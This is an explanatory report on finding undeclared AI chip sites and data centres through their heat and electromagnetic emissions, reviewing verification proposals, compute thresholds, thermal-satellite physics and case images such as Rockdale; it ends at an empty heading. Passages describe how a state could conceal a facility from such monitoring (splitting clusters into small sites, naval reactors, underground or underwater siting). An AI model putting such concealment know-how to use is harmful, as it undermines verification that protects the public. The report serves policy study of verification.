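# Finding hidden AI chips and data centres by their heat and electromagnetic emissions

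## What a hidden AI facility is and what it gives off

The most capable AI systems run on thousands of specialised chips at a time. These chips sit in data centres, buildings that hold racks of servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit AI development by limiting computing power. Chips are practical to regulate because inspectors can count them and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the advanced ones. Under most proposals, states would declare where their AI chips are and accept some form of monitoring there.

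An undeclared facility is a site with AI chips that its owner or state has not reported under such an agreement. Physical detection starts from two by-products of running the site. The operators cannot avoid releasing heat, and the electronics and power equipment unintentionally produce radio waves and magnetic fields, known as electromagnetic emissions.

### Why monitoring declared sites is not enough

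An agreement that monitored only declared sites would rely on the parties to declare every site honestly. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore divide verification into two tasks. One is checking that declared large-scale computing follows the rules, and the other is checking that none goes undeclared, which means looking for hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the work into three tasks according to where the chips are. These are ensuring that chips in monitored facilities are used within the rules, ensuring that newly made chips go to monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that are outside them. They expect the last task to fail first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks.

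Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and can trace 15.7 million of them to an owning company. Knowing the owner doesn't reveal where the chips are, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total. Investigators could probably also trace much of the 4.5 million chips without a known owner, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden, and it would fill ten sites of 100,000 chips, but there is no evidence that anyone is hiding so many.

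If the parties tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, they would only have to search for chips made before the agreement began. This is one reason why Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, trust tracking chips through their narrow supply chain more than spotting secret buildings. Another reason is distributed training, in which several data centres share one training run and so act as a single larger one. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conservatively assume that such sharing will lose almost no efficiency, in which case small data centres need monitoring as well as large ones. Baker and colleagues list satellite images as a supplement to their six main layers of verification.

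So none of these papers bases an agreement on physical search alone. Physical search serves to check the other measures, by testing whether the first declaration was complete and whether chips have since gone missing from the tracking system.

### No agreement in force requires it

As of the end of November 2026, no international agreement limits AI computing, so none requires anyone to look for undeclared facilities. The closest thing to a negotiation is between the United States and China. Roytburg (2026) reported on 24 September, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. A day later the White House announced a standing dialogue, with the next exchange to take place by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese State Council confirmed both in nearly the same words, which ChinaTechNews.com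 quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier set out an agenda covering methods for testing models before release, human control of the technology, and the alert channel. The agenda did not include locating or counting chips. Trump told reporters after the meeting that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would start.

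Bessent also described an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Press accounts of the summit mention no separate November session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

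Existing rules are unilateral. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such rules give the US government a reason to find out where chips are, but they don't oblige China to declare any. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify an agreement regulating data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

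### Searching, confirming and watching

The phrase "detecting a data centre" covers three tasks, and a method that works for one of them can be useless for another.

Searching a territory means looking for a facility whose location is unknown. The sensors have to cover a whole country or region, usually without that state's help. In practice, the searching state must use national technical means, which are its own satellites and other remote sensors. Cold War arms control also relied on these. Ruling out innocent buildings is as difficult as detecting the hidden facility. If a country has a million sizeable buildings, a method with a false positive rate of one in a thousand will wrongly flag about a thousand of them, along with the right one. Many will be look-alikes, ordinary buildings or plants whose signature resembles that of an AI data centre.

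Confirming a suspicion starts with an address, perhaps from a satellite image, an electricity record or an informant. Sensors can then be kept near the site for days. Koopmanschap and Barten call MASINT (measurement and signature intelligence, the identification of objects by physical traces) "a confirmation tool, not a search tool" because its instruments can pick up the vibration of compressors and fans, their noise, and the computers' electromagnetic emissions only from nearby. If the agreement provides for challenge inspections, which one party can demand at short notice, a confirmed suspicion would justify one.

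When inspectors watch a known site, they know where the chips are but need to find out whether they are running and whether their work matches the declaration. With the owner's consent, they can install cameras, power meters and devices that record traffic between chips. A side channel, a physical by-product such as power draw that reveals something about the computation, can be very informative here. An experiment that picks one up a few centimetres from a circuit board is good evidence about watching a known site but almost no evidence about searching for a hidden one. Reports of "detection" often don't state the distance.

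### How large a site the proposals would have to find

The search's difficulty depends first on the compute threshold, the amount of computing above which an agreement prohibits or monitors an activity. Proposals express it either as the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run (FLOP) or as the speed of a cluster of chips (FLOP per second). Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which give numbers.

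Limits on computing speed can be converted into numbers of NVIDIA H100s, the common unit. One H100 peaks at about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic usual in training. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit clusters above $10^{19}$ FLOP per second, or 10,000 H100s, and require a licence above $10^{17}$, or 100 H100s. The limits in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) are ten times higher, at 100,000 and 1,000 H100s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) has by far the lowest threshold, with monitoring starting at 16 H100s. Two servers hold that many chips, fit in a single rack and draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as two or three electric cars charging at home.

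Totals convert only if one also fixes the length of the training run. The number of chips needed is

$$N = \frac{C}{p \cdot u \cdot t}$$

where $C$ is the total FLOP, $p$ the peak speed of a chip, $u$ the share of that peak which the run achieves, and $t$ the time in seconds. Take $u$ as 40% and $t$ as 100 days, both of them plausible round figures. The $10^{27}$ FLOP at which Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would prohibit training then needs some 290,000 H100s. The $10^{25}$ of Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), needs about 2,900, and the $10^{24}$ of Scher and colleagues about 290. A violator with a year to spare could manage with little more than a quarter of each number.

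The same calculation helps explain why the threshold is as low as 16 chips. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, so one such site poses little threat to the ban on large training runs. But Scher and colleagues also prohibit post-training, the further training of an existing model, above $10^{23}$ FLOP, and 16 chips would reach that limit in six months. Eighteen sites of that size, if they could work together without losing efficiency, would complete the prohibited $10^{24}$ FLOP run in about 100 days.

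In the table, an H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100, whatever chips the site really uses.

| H100-equivalents | Power at 1 kW each | Power at 1.5 kW each | Speed limit at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 0.15 MW | Miotti and colleagues: licence |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1.5 MW | Aguirre: licence |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 15 MW | Miotti and colleagues: prohibition |
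| 100,000 | 100 MW | 150 MW | Aguirre: prohibition |

The two power columns differ in what they count. Koopmanschap and Barten assume 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kW each, which gives 100 MW for the largest size. Teague and colleagues arrive at about 150 MW for that size because they also count the servers and the network. NVIDIA rates the H100 itself at up to 700 watts, but its eight-chip server at up to 10.2 kW, or nearly 1.3 kW per chip, because the server also contains ordinary processors, memory and fans. Network switches use additional power. The higher figure is the better guide for detection, because a sensor outside the fence responds to the whole site. Both columns will overstate the power of newer sites, though, since later chips do more computing per watt.

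### From electricity to heat

A large site takes its electricity from a high-voltage line. Transformers step the voltage down, power supplies in the servers convert alternating current to direct current, and regulators beside each chip lower the voltage to about one volt. At that voltage, a 700-watt chip draws about 700 amperes. Each stage loses a little energy as heat, and the chip turns the rest into heat as its transistors charge and discharge billions of times a second. Computing stores no energy and does no mechanical work, and the light that leaves through optical fibres carries away almost no energy. A site that takes in 10 MW therefore gives off 10 MW of heat. Its designers can choose where the heat comes out and at what temperature, but they can't change the amount.

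Air or liquid carries heat from the chips to cooling equipment, which releases it outdoors. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 10 MW facility needs arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants, which are bulky enough to be a clue in ordinary photographs. The heat is very diluted when it leaves, since fans must move about 1,000 kg of air per second to remove 10 MW if the air warms by 10°C. A cooling tower that removed all the heat by evaporation would use about four litres of water per second, and the vapour would carry much of the heat away without making any surface hot. The roof over the servers may be hardly warmer than a warehouse roof, while the fans, coils and outlets stand out.

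Sensors can pick up such warm spots from a distance because every surface emits thermal infrared. The hotter the surface, the more it emits and the shorter the wavelengths. The emission peaks near 10 micrometres at 27 °C and near 4 at 400 °C, the temperature of a furnace part. Instruments use the mid-wave band (about 3 to 5 micrometres) and the long-wave band (about 8 to 14) because air is fairly transparent in both. Cooling equipment is only warm, so most of its radiation falls in the long-wave band. Mid-wave sensors suit hotter objects, and in daylight they also pick up reflected sunlight. The transparency of air also means that a plume of warm air barely shows up in either band, so the sensor records the temperature of solid surfaces and of any water droplets in the plume.

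### Electromagnetic emissions

The same chain of equipment also produces electromagnetic fields. Transformers and heavy cables produce magnetic fields that alternate at the mains frequency, 50 or 60 hertz. Power supplies switch their current on and off thousands to millions of times a second and emit at those frequencies. The chips and the wiring between them emit at frequencies up to the gigahertz range.

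How fast an emission fades depends on whether the receiver is in the near field or the far field. Close to a compact source, the field is mostly bound to the source and its strength falls with the cube of the distance, so at 100 metres it is a thousandth of what it was at 10. Further out, the emission is a radio wave that travels freely, and its strength falls only in proportion to distance. For a small source, the far field begins about a sixth of a wavelength away. At one gigahertz that is 5 centimetres, so practically any receiver outside the building is in the far field. At 50 hertz it is about 950 kilometres, so even a satellite in low orbit would be in a transformer's near field, though the field there would be too weak to measure. Gigahertz waves fade more slowly, but they start out weak because manufacturers have to limit interference with radio reception, and they reach the receiver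 mixed with signals from phones, broadcasters and every other computer in the neighbourhood.

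## Three views on whether hidden facilities can be found

An undeclared facility must release heat, but researchers who study how to verify AI agreements hold three views on whether anyone would find it. Some expect outside observation to expose large sites. Others expect the search for hidden sites to fail before any other part of enforcement does. A third group would use sensing only alongside inspections, supplier records and informants. These views overlap, and Scher and Thiergart give arguments for more than one.

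### Large sites are hard to hide

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues make the most direct case for outside observation. They call infrared imaging "particularly promising" because computing hardware gives off a great deal of heat that is "difficult to mask". They also expect ordinary images to help, since commercial satellites resolve details less than a metre across and could show cooling units or the movement of equipment. They suggest training software to sort the images, an approach borrowed from nuclear non-proliferation.

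Satellites can observe a state without its consent, but Wasil and colleagues suggest that states could still promise not to interfere with each other's sensors, as the United States and Russia did in their START nuclear treaties. They cite two precedents for satellite monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections. Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, used commercial images to reveal new tunnelling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. In both cases the analysts knew where to look, so the precedents support using satellites to watch a known site or confirm a suspicion, but are much weaker evidence that satellites can find hidden sites by searching a whole country.

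Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips run and are cooled constantly. An office or warehouse warms in the sun and cools at night, so images taken at different hours might let an analyst tell the two kinds of building apart. Scher and Thiergart do not report testing this.

They also rate the feasibility of infrared satellites as "High", with less than a year needed to put the method in place. "High" means that they know of no major technological hurdle, not that the method would find a large share of hidden sites. The ratings assume political will on the scale of the American response to the 9/11 attacks, and the two authors have low confidence in most of them. They give the same rating to ordinary satellite images, spies and the tracking of payments. The only earlier work they cite for infrared is the paper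 by Wasil and colleagues, who compiled their methods from the literature and informal interviews with experts. The two papers therefore offer one plausible argument from physics, with no field trial to support it.

Neither group claims that the method always works. Wasil and colleagues list underground construction and releasing heat into a large body of water as ways to evade remote sensing, and say that no single method is foolproof. Scher and Thiergart think a search for data centres may be effective if only sites with more than 50,000 chips (drawing about 65 MW, by their figures) matter, but even then they would not let an agreement depend on it.

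### The search fails before the other measures do

Koopmanschap and Barten predict that the search will be the first measure to fail. They base this on each measure's "enforcement breaking point", which is how far the compute threshold can fall before the measure stops working.

Their main reason is that the other two tasks have a fallback. If inspectors can't establish what the chips in a monitored facility are doing, they can insist that the operator cut the power. If the parties lose track of new chips, they can halt production, because the industry has so few suppliers. One company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Searchers have no similar fallback, because they can't switch off a hidden site without knowing where it is.

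A smaller site is also harder to find because it gives off less heat, draws less power and needs less distinctive cooling equipment. It employs fewer people who might talk and leaves fewer permits and invoices, and more ordinary buildings could contain it. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that a low enough threshold would also make secret chip factories practical. But such a factory would be larger and easier to spot than a data centre at the same threshold, so the search for data centres would still fail first.

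They expect the threshold to fall because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10,000 H100s today would take about 1,100 in two years, so a violator could use a site a ninth of the size. Better chips would shrink the site further, unless the violator had only chips from before the agreement. Baker and colleagues accept the trend and doubt that anyone could prevent violations at a fixed level of computing indefinitely. They therefore set verification the more modest goal of overseeing the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against what those systems can do.

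Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion by considering how a violator would hide. In their scenario, a state with billions of dollars to spend splits 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres, with 5,000 in each. The state could afford this even if it made the training run 30% more expensive. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to stand out. They think the state could fairly easily hide the difference in cooling between an AI site and another data centre. It might also avoid the public grid by using a naval reactor, which can produce tens of megawatts or more.

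Another of their reasons for tracking chips instead of buildings is that a rule making states disclose every data centre above 5 MW would expose classified government networks. Most of the inspectors' visits would also be wasted, because when they wrote, more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI.

Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison has a limit that favours the first view. They consider only technical feasibility and assume the parties have implemented the other measures. They don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or whether sovereignty would get in the way. A state that bars inspectors defeats on-site monitoring at any threshold, but satellites still pass overhead. Even if the search is the first measure to fail under a cooperative agreement, it may be the only one left when cooperation breaks down.

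### Sensing as one measure among several

Baker and colleagues assign methods to four checks that a full verification system must make. Inspectors must establish that declared computing matched its owner's description, that it complied with the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that nobody has a large undeclared cluster. They use "layer" only for a set of methods that covers all four checks and could therefore verify an agreement alone.

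Three of the six layers use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Thermal images can help only with the fourth check, so satellites can't form a layer. Even for that check they cover only part of the problem, because a violator could install undeclared AI chips inside a known data centre, where extra heat would not look suspicious.

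Baker and colleagues list satellite images among 15 supplements to the layers, along with inspections of suspect sites and records from data-centre suppliers. They consider every supplement either too narrow or clearly possible to circumvent. Inspectors need some other method to locate a site first, and all of these methods are less effective when a violator spreads the chips over many small clusters. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowers and a documented chain of custody for chips to work better in that case.

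Satellites can still be useful when a violator knows how to avoid them, because avoiding them takes money and other people's help. A state that builds a data centre underwater may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of doing so, and an employee there could report it. Even a large AI project that needs no special construction involves many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the workers who build and maintain the data centres.

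This reliance on people is also the scheme's weak point. A state could restrict a secret project to a small group that it vets and watches, and AI systems that can do more of the engineering will reduce the staff required. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of the three personnel layers would be. They point out that a sensible violator will exploit whichever of the four checks is least likely to catch them, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest check. If chip records are incomplete and nobody talks, the weakest check is the one for undeclared clusters.

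Harack and colleagues instead rely mainly on what they call unilateral means, which include satellites and intelligence operations, to deal with undeclared sites. These can show in broad terms what a rival is investing in computing and electricity, which limits how much it can leave out of its declarations. They can't reliably show in detail what a data centre computes, so for that Harack and colleagues propose using features in the chips and verification devices installed elsewhere in the data centre. The devices might be ready after as little as several months of focused work, whereas new chip features would take years to become widespread.

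They trust informants and interviews less than Baker and colleagues do. They judge that methods that depend on personnel are quick to set up and useful in parallel, but less suited to verifying an agreement on their own. The two groups agree on using several methods but disagree about which of them should be relied on to find a hidden site. A sharper thermal satellite adds little if informants and chip records would reveal most hidden sites anyway, but a good deal if states have to rely on what they can observe for themselves.

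### How far the views really differ

None of these authors claims that remote sensing could find a single rack of AI servers. Koopmanschap and Barten see nothing distinctive on the outside of even a site with 100 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen chips to be hard to tell from other computers at a distance. Wasil and colleagues make their claims about large-scale infrastructure, and Baker and colleagues limit their study to thousands of chips that run for months. Whichever view is right, an agreement that starts monitoring at 16 chips would therefore have to rely on declarations, chip records and informants for sites that small.

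At the other extreme, researchers who give sizes expect searchers to have a good chance of finding a very large site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the size that Scher and Thiergart mention. The gap is partly due to different assumptions, since Koopmanschap and Barten's figure is for an owner who makes no effort to hide, while Scher and Thiergart have a determined state in mind. Once Koopmanschap and Barten allow for concealment, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents either. The main dispute is about sites of roughly 1,000 to 100,000 chips and how much a capable state can do to disguise them.

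Six questions decide most of it:

- What does a data centre's heat look like from orbit? The first view depends on a satellite being able to separate a working site from its surroundings, and on a steady temperature being unusual enough to serve as a clue.
- How small can a site be before it looks like any other building? If the limit is close to 1,000 chips, splitting a cluster into sites of 5,000 would no longer protect a violator.
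- How far do electromagnetic emissions carry? Wasil and colleagues include "other electromagnetic signatures" among the things that remote sensing could detect, without giving a distance. Koopmanschap and Barten, who would use such sensors only to confirm a suspicion, didn't analyse the method in detail.
- What would access to the ground or the airspace add? Koopmanschap and Barten think aircraft would mostly show the same exteriors as satellites, only more sharply, and the searched state can close its airspace.
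- Does putting a site underground or under water hide it, or does it only move the clues? Intelligence agencies already have ways to detect underground construction, but Scher and Thiergart warn that these may not distinguish a data centre from any other tunnel or bunker.
- Do several imperfect methods still work together against an owner who knows about all of them? Wasil and colleagues hope that each will cover the gaps in the others. That depends on whether one act of concealment can defeat several of them at once.

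## What thermal satellites can see

A thermal satellite measures how much infrared radiation reaches it from each patch of ground, and software calculates the patch's temperature from that. This works well for the sea or a large field, where the temperature hardly changes from one pixel to the next. Data centres are harder to measure, because only a small part of the site is noticeably warm and temperatures around the site vary almost as much as those within it.

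### From radiation to temperature

The calculation starts from Planck's law, which gives the radiation $B$ that a perfect emitter at temperature $T$ sends out at wavelength $\lambda$:

$$B(\lambda,T)=\frac{2hc^2}{\lambda^5}\cdot\frac{1}{e^{hc/\lambda kT}-1}$$

Here $h$ is Planck's constant, $c$ the speed of light and $k$ Boltzmann's constant. If a surface at 27 °C warms by 10 kelvin (K, the same size as a degree Celsius), it emits about 17% more at 10 micrometres and about 47% more at 4 micrometres. Mid-wave sensors therefore get more contrast, but their signal is about 14 times weaker. They can also produce sharper images, because the blur from a telescope mirror of a given width is proportional to the wavelength.

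Real surfaces emit less than a perfect emitter, and the air changes the radiation on its way up. The sensor actually receives

$$L=\tau\left[\varepsilon B(\lambda,T)+(1-\varepsilon)L_{\text{down}}\right]+L_{\text{air}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the surface's emissivity, the share of a perfect emitter's radiation that it gives off. The surface reflects the remaining share of whatever falls on it, $L_{\text{down}}$, which comes from the sky and, by day, the sun. The air lets through a share $\tau$ of the total and adds some radiation of its own, $L_{\text{air}}$. To find $T$, the software needs values for everything else. Weather data provide good estimates for the air, but nobody knows the emissivity of every roof in a country.

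Most paints, tiles, soils and water have an emissivity above 0.9. Bare metal can be below 0.3, so it mostly reflects the cold sky and seems much colder than it is. eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu* reproduces pictures from a night-time test flight over north-west England, made at 2,400 metres with a camera intended for a thermal satellite. Buildings that probably have metal roofs appear almost black, while small lakes, which cool more slowly than land, are bright. At a wavelength of 10 micrometres, even an error of 0.01 in the emissivity shifts the calculated temperature by about half a degree.

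Reflected sunlight also causes errors in the mid-wave band. A surface that reflects a tenth of the sunlight falling on it can seem several degrees too warm at midday, and the error can be far larger for bare metal. The long-wave band contains very little sunlight, but the sun still heats the roofs.

### A 10 MW site, pixel by pixel

The following numbers are an illustration and don't describe a real facility. Suppose that a site gives off 10 MW through cooling equipment with 500 square metres of surface visible from above, and that this surface is 10 K warmer than its surroundings. For a small temperature difference $\Delta T$, a surface of area $A$ radiates more than its surroundings by

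$$\Delta P\approx 4\sigma T^3\,\Delta T\,A$$

where $\sigma$ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, $5.67\times10^{-8}$ W/m²K⁴. At 300 K this gives about 6 watts per square metre for each kelvin, or roughly 30 kW for the whole surface. That is 0.3% of the heat, and it is all that a thermal camera has to work with, because the rest leaves with warm air or water vapour.

How much the surface stands out then depends on the spatial resolution. The average temperature rise in a pixel is the surface's rise multiplied by the share of the pixel it fills. A pixel 100 metres wide covers 10,000 square metres, so the equipment fills 5% of it and raises the average by 0.5 K. If the equipment lies where four pixels meet, each rises by little more than 0.1 K. A pixel 3.5 metres wide covers about 12 square metres, so the equipment fills about 40 pixels, all of which show the full 10 K if it forms one solid block.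 Gaps of cooler roof between the fans would reduce the contrast.

A site a tenth the size, with proportionally less equipment, would fill about four of the small pixels. Most large office blocks have enough rooftop air conditioning to produce a warm patch of that size.

The assumed 10 K is also high for some types of cooling. On a hot, dry day, an evaporative tower can cool its water below the air temperature, so the tower may be no warmer than its surroundings. With fans, the temperature rise depends on how fast they move the air. Doubling the airflow halves the rise for the same heat, so two sites at the same surface temperature can differ severalfold in power.

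### Roofs by day and by night

Good thermal sensors can detect temperature differences of about 0.1 K, so a rise of 0.5 K is measurable. The difficulty is knowing what the temperature would have been without the data centre.

On a sunny afternoon, a dark roof can be 30 K hotter than a white one beside it. If half of a 100-metre pixel changed from dark to white roofing, its average temperature would fall by about 15 K, thirty times the effect of the 10 MW site. Even at 3.5-metre resolution, a patch 10 K warmer than its neighbours could be a strip of black roofing felt. Car parks are a similar problem. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* (2025) reports that the first images from SatVu, a British thermal satellite operator, showed heat spreading from sunlit concrete parking lots in Las Vegas.

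Roofs cool at night, and by the early hours those made of similar materials usually differ by only a few kelvin. Equipment that is 10 K warmer then stands out clearly in a high-resolution image. In a 100-metre pixel, however, it raises the reading by only 0.5 K. That is still less than the ordinary difference between neighbouring blocks of buildings, because concrete and tarmac release heat stored during the day and metal roofs look colder than they are. Night images with small pixels are therefore by far the best for this search, but no commercial satellite provided them until recently.

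### The satellites in orbit

Two long-running public systems, Landsat and ECOSTRESS, provide most of the free thermal images at moderate resolution. Landsat 8 and 9 are US government satellites that photograph nearly all the world's land. ECOSTRESS is a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, which passes over a given place at different hours on different days. HotSat-2, SatVu's current satellite, takes much sharper images but covers only a small area at a time.

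| Instrument | Band | Pixel width | Rise in the 10 MW illustration | When it takes images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | Long-wave | 100 m | 0.5 K in one pixel | Mid-morning, every 8 days between them; some nights |
| ECOSTRESS | Long-wave | About 70 m | 1 K in one pixel | Varying hours, every few days |
| HotSat-2 | Mid-wave | 3.5 m | 10 K in about 40 pixels | Near noon and midnight |

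Landsat's thermal data are resampled to 30-metre pixels to match its other images. This makes the pictures look sharper but doesn't improve the underlying measurement.

SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, worked only from June to December 2023. SpaceNews reported in 2024 that the company planned to launch two replacements in 2025, but HotSat-2 didn't reach orbit until 30 March 2026. The World Meteorological Organization's catalogue entry, *Satellite: HOTSAT-2*, lists it as operational at an altitude of 512 km. It crosses the equator at noon local solar time on one side of the Earth and at midnight on the other. Commercial service began in June 2026, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026).

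HotSat-3 is late as well. In April, SatVu (2026) expected it to join its constellation "later this year", and the manufacturer, SSTL, was preparing it for final tests, but no launch had been reported by the end of November. In the longer term, SatVu plans to have ten satellites that could photograph a place up to 20 times a day, according to Payload's *SatVu positions thermal imaging as the missing EO layer* (2026). Aistech Space, a Spanish competitor, launched its second commercial thermal satellite of the year in May and wants 48 in orbit by 2030, according to Europa Press' *Aistech Space completa el lanzamiento de Hydra 3, su segundo satélite comercial* (2026).

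More satellites would help with clouds, which block both infrared bands. No infrared camera can photograph a building through thick cloud, although SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises investors monitoring "regardless of weather". Clouds cover somewhat more than half of the world's land at any moment. If each pass had an independent 45% chance of a clear view, five passes would give a 95% chance of at least one. In practice, cloudy weather lasts for days or weeks, so the wait for a clear view is longer in the places where it matters most.

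Coverage is a bigger obstacle to searching a whole country. According to the same SatVu article, a scene covers 16 square kilometres, so China's area of about 9.6 million square kilometres would take 600,000 scenes. A satellite that took 1,000 clear scenes a day over China would need more than a year and a half to photograph it once. Searchers could leave out deserts and mountains far from any power line, but they would still have only one image of each place, which can't show whether a warm patch persists. It would be more practical to order fine thermal images only of places already suspected on other evidence.

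### The Rockdale image

In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a thermal image, at 3.5-metre resolution, of a very large bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas. Rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards stand out by their heat. SatVu says the pattern clearly shows which parts of the site were active and which were dormant.

The company didn't name the mine. The Space.com article points to one owned by Riot Platforms, which has a capacity of 700 MW. Riot Platforms' *Rockdale* describes seven buildings, some cooled by air and some by immersing the machines in liquid. At 1 kW each, 700 MW would power 700,000 H100-equivalents. The image therefore doesn't show whether a site of 10 MW, or even 100 MW, would be visible.

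SatVu's release gives no temperatures and no estimate of the power in use. It also doesn't compare the supposedly active and dormant parts with the operator's records, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it identified them correctly. The release describes the image as showing "near-real-time activity", but Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that HotSat-1 took it before its camera failed. The image must have been about two years old when SatVu released it, and SatVu had no working satellite at the time.

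SatVu also has a commercial interest in how people interpret the picture. It sells thermal data to investors who want to know that a data centre has started operating before its owner announces it. Payload lists hedge funds, traders and commodities analysts among the likely customers. These customers already have the address and often the construction schedule, so their interest isn't evidence that the images could find a hidden site.

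The image does show that a small commercial satellite can distinguish warm equipment from the rest of a computing site, which Landsat couldn't have done. If an agreement required a declared site to shut down, repeated images of this quality could be good evidence that its cooling plant was still running.

### Independent studies

Very little evidence comes from outside the company. There seems to be no peer-reviewed study that has measured how often thermal satellites detect data centres, and no published list of sites where they failed to. The successful examples are therefore hard to interpret, because someone who found nothing unusual in an image would have had little reason to publish it.

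In a University of Wisconsin–Madison poster, Friedland (2025) examined the QTS Atlanta 1 data centre with Landsat 8 images from January to June 2022. The site appears warmer than its surroundings, which Friedland interprets as excess heat from the servers. But the poster gives no temperatures and doesn't compare the site with other large roofs. A warehouse with a similarly dark roof might look just as warm in a mid-morning image, so the poster doesn't establish that the servers were the cause.

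*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, reports warming that would be easy to detect if it were real. The study used temperature data from NASA's MODIS sensors on a 500-metre grid and covered 8,472 data centres outside dense urban areas, selected from a database of more than 11,000. For each site, it subtracted the average temperature of the preceding years from the temperature after the data centre began operating. The average rise was about 2 °C, with individual sites between 0.3 and 9.1 °C. The study also found a rise of 1 °C as far as 4.5 km away.

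These figures are far too large for the heat that data centres release. The 10 MW site in the illustration would warm a 500-metre pixel by an average of 0.02 K, a hundredth of the reported rise. The reported wider effect is even harder to explain. A surface that is 1 K warmer radiates about 6 watts more per square metre, or nearly 400 MW over a circle with a radius of 4.5 km. If all 8,472 sites had this effect, the extra radiation would be about 3.3 million MW, close to the world's entire electricity output. Many of the circles overlap, which lowers the total, but data centres use only around 2% of that output.

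Replacing fields with roofs and tarmac could cause real warming, because those surfaces absorb sunlight and don't cool by evaporation. The preprint doesn't compare data centres with other new buildings, so it can't show how much of its result comes from this effect. Construction doesn't fully explain the result either, since it changes the ground months before a site opens, while the reported jump comes at the opening. Even the least affected site became warmer, which is odd because ordinary weather should have made some sites cooler. The preprint is therefore weak evidence about the heat of data centres and no evidence that a searcher could find one by its heat.

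### Warm, running, or full of AI chips

Reports about thermal images often treat three claims as one. The weakest is that a site is warm, which a single image can support once the analyst has accounted for sunlight and emissivity.

To claim that a site is running, an analyst needs a comparison, such as an earlier image of the same equipment when idle. The best public example is in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), which reports that HotSat-2 recorded heat at the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Santiago de Cuba on 25 April, two days before the Cuban government announced the refinery's first products from domestic crude oil. Outsiders can check this claim to some extent against the announcement, but they have no such check for Rockdale. But SatVu chose the example and knew where to look, and parts of a working refinery are hundreds of degrees hotter than a data centre's cooling equipment.

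SatVu goes further with the Gorgon gas plant in Australia, which it describes as running at half capacity, but it doesn't publish the operator's figures for comparison. Estimating a data centre's output this way would be even harder, because airflow, evaporation and the weather all change how warm the equipment gets at a given power. A searcher who knew the cooling system in detail might make a rough estimate, but would rarely know that much about a hidden site.

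Analysts can't tell from heat whether a site houses AI chips, because a megawatt used by AI chips warms a cooling coil exactly as much as a megawatt used by web servers. SatVu presents its Rockdale image as a view inside "a major U.S. data centre", but the site's bitcoin mining machines can perform only one kind of calculation and can't train AI. To identify AI chips, analysts need other clues, such as the type of visible cooling equipment, purchase records or an inspection.

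### Does a steady temperature give a data centre away?

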